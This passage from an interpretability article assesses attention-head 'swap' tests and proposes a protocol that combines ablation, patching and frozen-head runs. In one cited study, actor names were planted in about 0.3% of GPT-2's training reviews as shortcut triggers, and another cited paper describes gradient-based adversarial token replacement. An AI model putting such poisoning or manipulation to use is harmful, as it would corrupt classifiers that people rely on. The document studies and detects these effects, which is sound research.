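Most of the information about the names reached the markers by around layer 16. A head in layer 20 could therefore get information about a name by attending to a marker. Swapping that head's top-attended token would then replace the marker with an identical one and have no effect.

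Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the same could happen with punctuation, because a full stop may accumulate information about the sentence before it. For late heads, the word at the top-attended position can be the wrong one to exchange. Patching the internal vector at that position is a more direct test.

### Answers that are not fixed labels

A language model can write any text, so the donor may have no label that the host's prediction could switch to. The easiest solution is a forced choice. Eshuijs and colleagues used a prompt that offered A for a negative review and B for a positive one, and compared only the scores of those two letters. For a question with a short open answer, the experimenter could compare the scores of the model's answers to the two unaltered inputs.

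The test is harder to apply to long chains of reasoning, because the same answer can follow from many different texts. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) looks only at the final answer. It blocks attention to 20% of the tokens in a model's reasoning and lets the model continue from there. Blocking the tokens that pass on the most information towards the answer often changed it, while blocking random tokens or those that pass on the least had little effect. The random condition is a useful control, but a changed answer is an undirected flip, since there is no donor answer to move towards.

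### Does a head's attention predict its effect?

In the film-review study, attention and influence went together. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify reviews after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the training set, which was enough for GPT-2 to learn them as shortcuts. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor's name to 54.3% with the name from the negative reviews.

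They then replaced each head's output with its output for a neutral name of the same token length and gender. A head in the last layer had the largest effect, and it attended more to the planted name than to random names. Ablating this head and others whose outputs strongly favoured one label reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point.

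Khan and colleagues found no such agreement at the level of heads. In their fine-tuned version of Laya, they replaced each of the 448 heads' outputs with an average and measured how far the option with the misplaced correct name led the option with the correct description. The lead was 7.5 before any ablation. The table shows two heads with the largest effects and one with a smaller effect:

| Layer and head | Marker's attention to its own option's name | Fall in the lead after ablation | Fall in the share of questions where the model follows the name |
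|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | 71.8% | 3.81 | 8.8 points |
| 15.4 | 0.0% | 3.70 | 8.8 points |
| 21.14 | 73.6% | 1.10 | 2.5 points |

Across all 448 heads, attention to the name and the effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.01. Across groups of four neighbouring layers, the correlation was 0.73, but the groups overlapped, so the evidence for that figure is weaker than it looks.

A flip rate would mislead for both of the top heads. Head 16.3's top-attended token would usually be the name, and when the names were moved, this model's answer followed them on 58.8% of all 951 questions. The flip rate would therefore attribute the whole effect to the head, although ablating it changed the result by only 8.8 points, or seven of 80 questions. Head 15.4's top-attended token would be some other token, so the test could miss the head's effect entirely. The ablation covered every position, so this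 head may matter because of what it adds to tokens that the markers attend to later.

The name's influence was spread over many heads. Blocking attention from every marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the share of name-following answers from 66.9% to 16.2% on a sample of 320 questions, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. Ablating the ten heads with the largest effects reduced the share only from 75.0% to 66.9% on types of question that the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. Ablating ten random heads reduced it to 73.6% on average. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect, whereas Khan and colleagues had predicted at least half. The questions were synthetic and all the models were versions of Laya, so other models may have more specialised heads.

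### Dependence that an exchange would miss

Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, counted how many tokens they had to replace before a prediction changed. Their models predict whether a test of Java code should expect an exception, an error that the program signals. They ranked the tokens in each input by a gradient-based score, then replaced them one at a time with a generic placeholder, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model no longer predicted an exception.

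| | Model with 110 million parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that flipped | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Median number of replacements before a flip | 4 | 198 |
| Median share of the replaceable tokens | 2.4% | 90.1% |
| Flips where the last replaced token was structural | 97.8% | 23.4% |

Structural tokens are those that lay out the code, such as newlines, tabs and brackets. In the smaller model, newlines alone accounted for 82.4% of the flips. Removing the documentation that states when an exception should occur had almost no effect. Even among inputs with such documentation, accuracy fell by at most 0.54 percentage points.

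The swap could not have revealed this dependence on newlines, because replacing one newline with another leaves the text unchanged. It can reveal dependence only on tokens that differ between the two inputs, so an experimenter who varies only meaningful words could easily miss a model's reliance on formatting.

However, earlier replacements stay in place, so the last token only completes a change that the others began. The median also depends on how the tokens are ranked. It rose from 4 to 11 when Hossain and colleagues computed the gradient scores at the smaller model's input instead of at layer 6. They report no comparison with replacing tokens in random order. With 90% of the tokens gone, the larger model's flips are weak evidence about which tokens it normally uses.

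A donor's word may also be a poor replacement. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) tests an attack that uses gradients to search for effective replacements, and a single replacement flipped 31.7% of sentiment examples. Running such a search alongside the swap would show how many examples flip with another one-word replacement but not with the donor's word.

The flip rate can be low even when a route is fully intact. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with altered names, including some names moved onto the wrong descriptions. It followed a misplaced name on only 11.2% of the sampled questions. When they blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the figure rose to 55.9%. The names still reached the markers, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

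### A full protocol

A fair test needs texts in which an exchange changes one word and leaves an ordinary sentence. Consider these two reviews:

- *The plot was clever. The acting was superb.*
- *The plot was clumsy. The acting was dreadful.*

Swapping the last adjectives gives *The plot was clever. The acting was dreadful*, a normal mixed review. The host and the altered host are a matched pair, differing in one word.

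The two original reviews should differ in more than one place. If they differed only in the last adjective, swapping it would turn each review into the other, and an accurate model would always flip its prediction. A head's flip rate would measure only how often the head attended most to that adjective.

With texts like these, the test could go as follows.

1. Write many pairs of texts with opposite labels that share a sentence frame and differ in several slots. In each slot, use words with the same grammatical role and the same number of tokens. Keep the pairs that the model classifies correctly.
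2. Run the model on both texts. Record the class margin and the attention from the last position in every head. Leave out sinks, and add up the weights of tokens that belong to one word.
3. For each head, find the host's top-attended word and replace it with the donor's word from the same slot. If both texts have the same word there, record the head as untested on that pair.
4. Make control swaps in the other slots, in a random slot, and with a synonym that shouldn't change the answer, to separate the effect of the head's ranking from the effect of any exchange.
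5. Report the average shift in the margin as well as the directed flip rate, both with confidence intervals.
6. Report every head, including those with no effect.
7. Repeat each swap with the head's output frozen at its value on the host.

The third step selects the donor's word by its slot, because otherwise the sentence might not make sense. The original procedure instead uses attention to select the donor's word as well.

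The confidence intervals matter because samples are often small. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, a rate of 42.5% on 80 questions had a 95% interval from 32.3% to 53.4%. They estimated how much average margins varied by repeatedly resampling the questions. Resampling whole sentence frames would be better in the protocol above, since swaps within the same frame aren't independent.

Reporting every head makes it harder to mistake chance results for real effects. If none of 448 heads had any effect, about 22 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. An experimenter who wants to single out some heads can choose them on one set of texts and measure their effects on another, as Khan and colleagues did.

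The swaps take little compute because heads that rank the same word first share the same altered text. The last step takes more because it needs a separate run for each head and each swap. This step would take 57,600 runs for the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 and 200 pairs of texts swapped in both directions. That is practical for a small model. Khan and colleagues' search through 448 heads took about 36,000 runs on 80 questions, and they ran their experiments on a single graphics card.

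### Repeating the swap with a frozen head

The final step measures how much of the swap's effect passes through one head. The experimenter stores the head's output on the original host, runs the model on the altered host, and puts the stored output back in at every position. Everything else responds to the new word as usual. If M is the class margin, then

effect through the head = M(altered host) − M(altered host, with the head's output frozen)

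Suppose that the host is the positive review above and that "dreadful" replaces "superb". The margin is the score for *negative* minus the score for *positive*. Three heads all rank "superb" first in the host, and the model's other parts also contribute to the margin. In the simplest case these contributions add up:

| Part of the model | Contribution on the host | Contribution after the swap | Margin after the swap if this part is frozen | Effect through this part |
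|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Head 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 | 0.3 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Everything else | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole model | −2.0 | +1.0 | | 3.0 |

The swap moves the margin from −2.0 to +1.0, which flips the prediction and counts as a flip for all three heads. Freezing the heads one at a time shows how much each contributes to the change. With head 1 frozen, its contribution stays at −1.2 instead of rising to +0.6, so the margin is 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the prediction stays positive. Head 1 therefore accounts for 60% of the change in margin, and this flip depends on it. Head 2 accounts for 10%, and the prediction still flips when it is frozen. Head 3 accounts for none of the change, although its flip rate on this swap is the same as head 1's.

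The shares add up to 100% only if the parts don't affect one another. Suppose head 2 is in a later layer and its contribution changed only because head 1's output changed. Freezing head 1 then also returns head 2's contribution to −0.5, and the margin falls to −1.2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = −1.1. The effect through head 1 is now 2.1, which includes the 0.3 that passes through head 2. Freezing head 2 still gives 0.3, so adding the two effects would count that 0.3 twice. To isolate head 1's direct effect, the experimenter can freeze head 1 at its host value and hold head 2 at the value it had after the ordinary swap. The margin is then −0.8 again, and the direct effect is 1.8.

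It is also worth making the opposite change described earlier, which patches the head's output from the altered host into a run on the original host. If the two methods give clearly different effects, no single percentage describes the head's share.

Eshuijs and colleagues ran a test of this opposite kind on their film-review model. Replacing a neutral name with the name of the actor from the negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. They then kept the neutral name and inserted the actor's effect only along the route from the first feedforward layer through the heads they had identified. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, so this route reproduced a little over half of the actor's effect.
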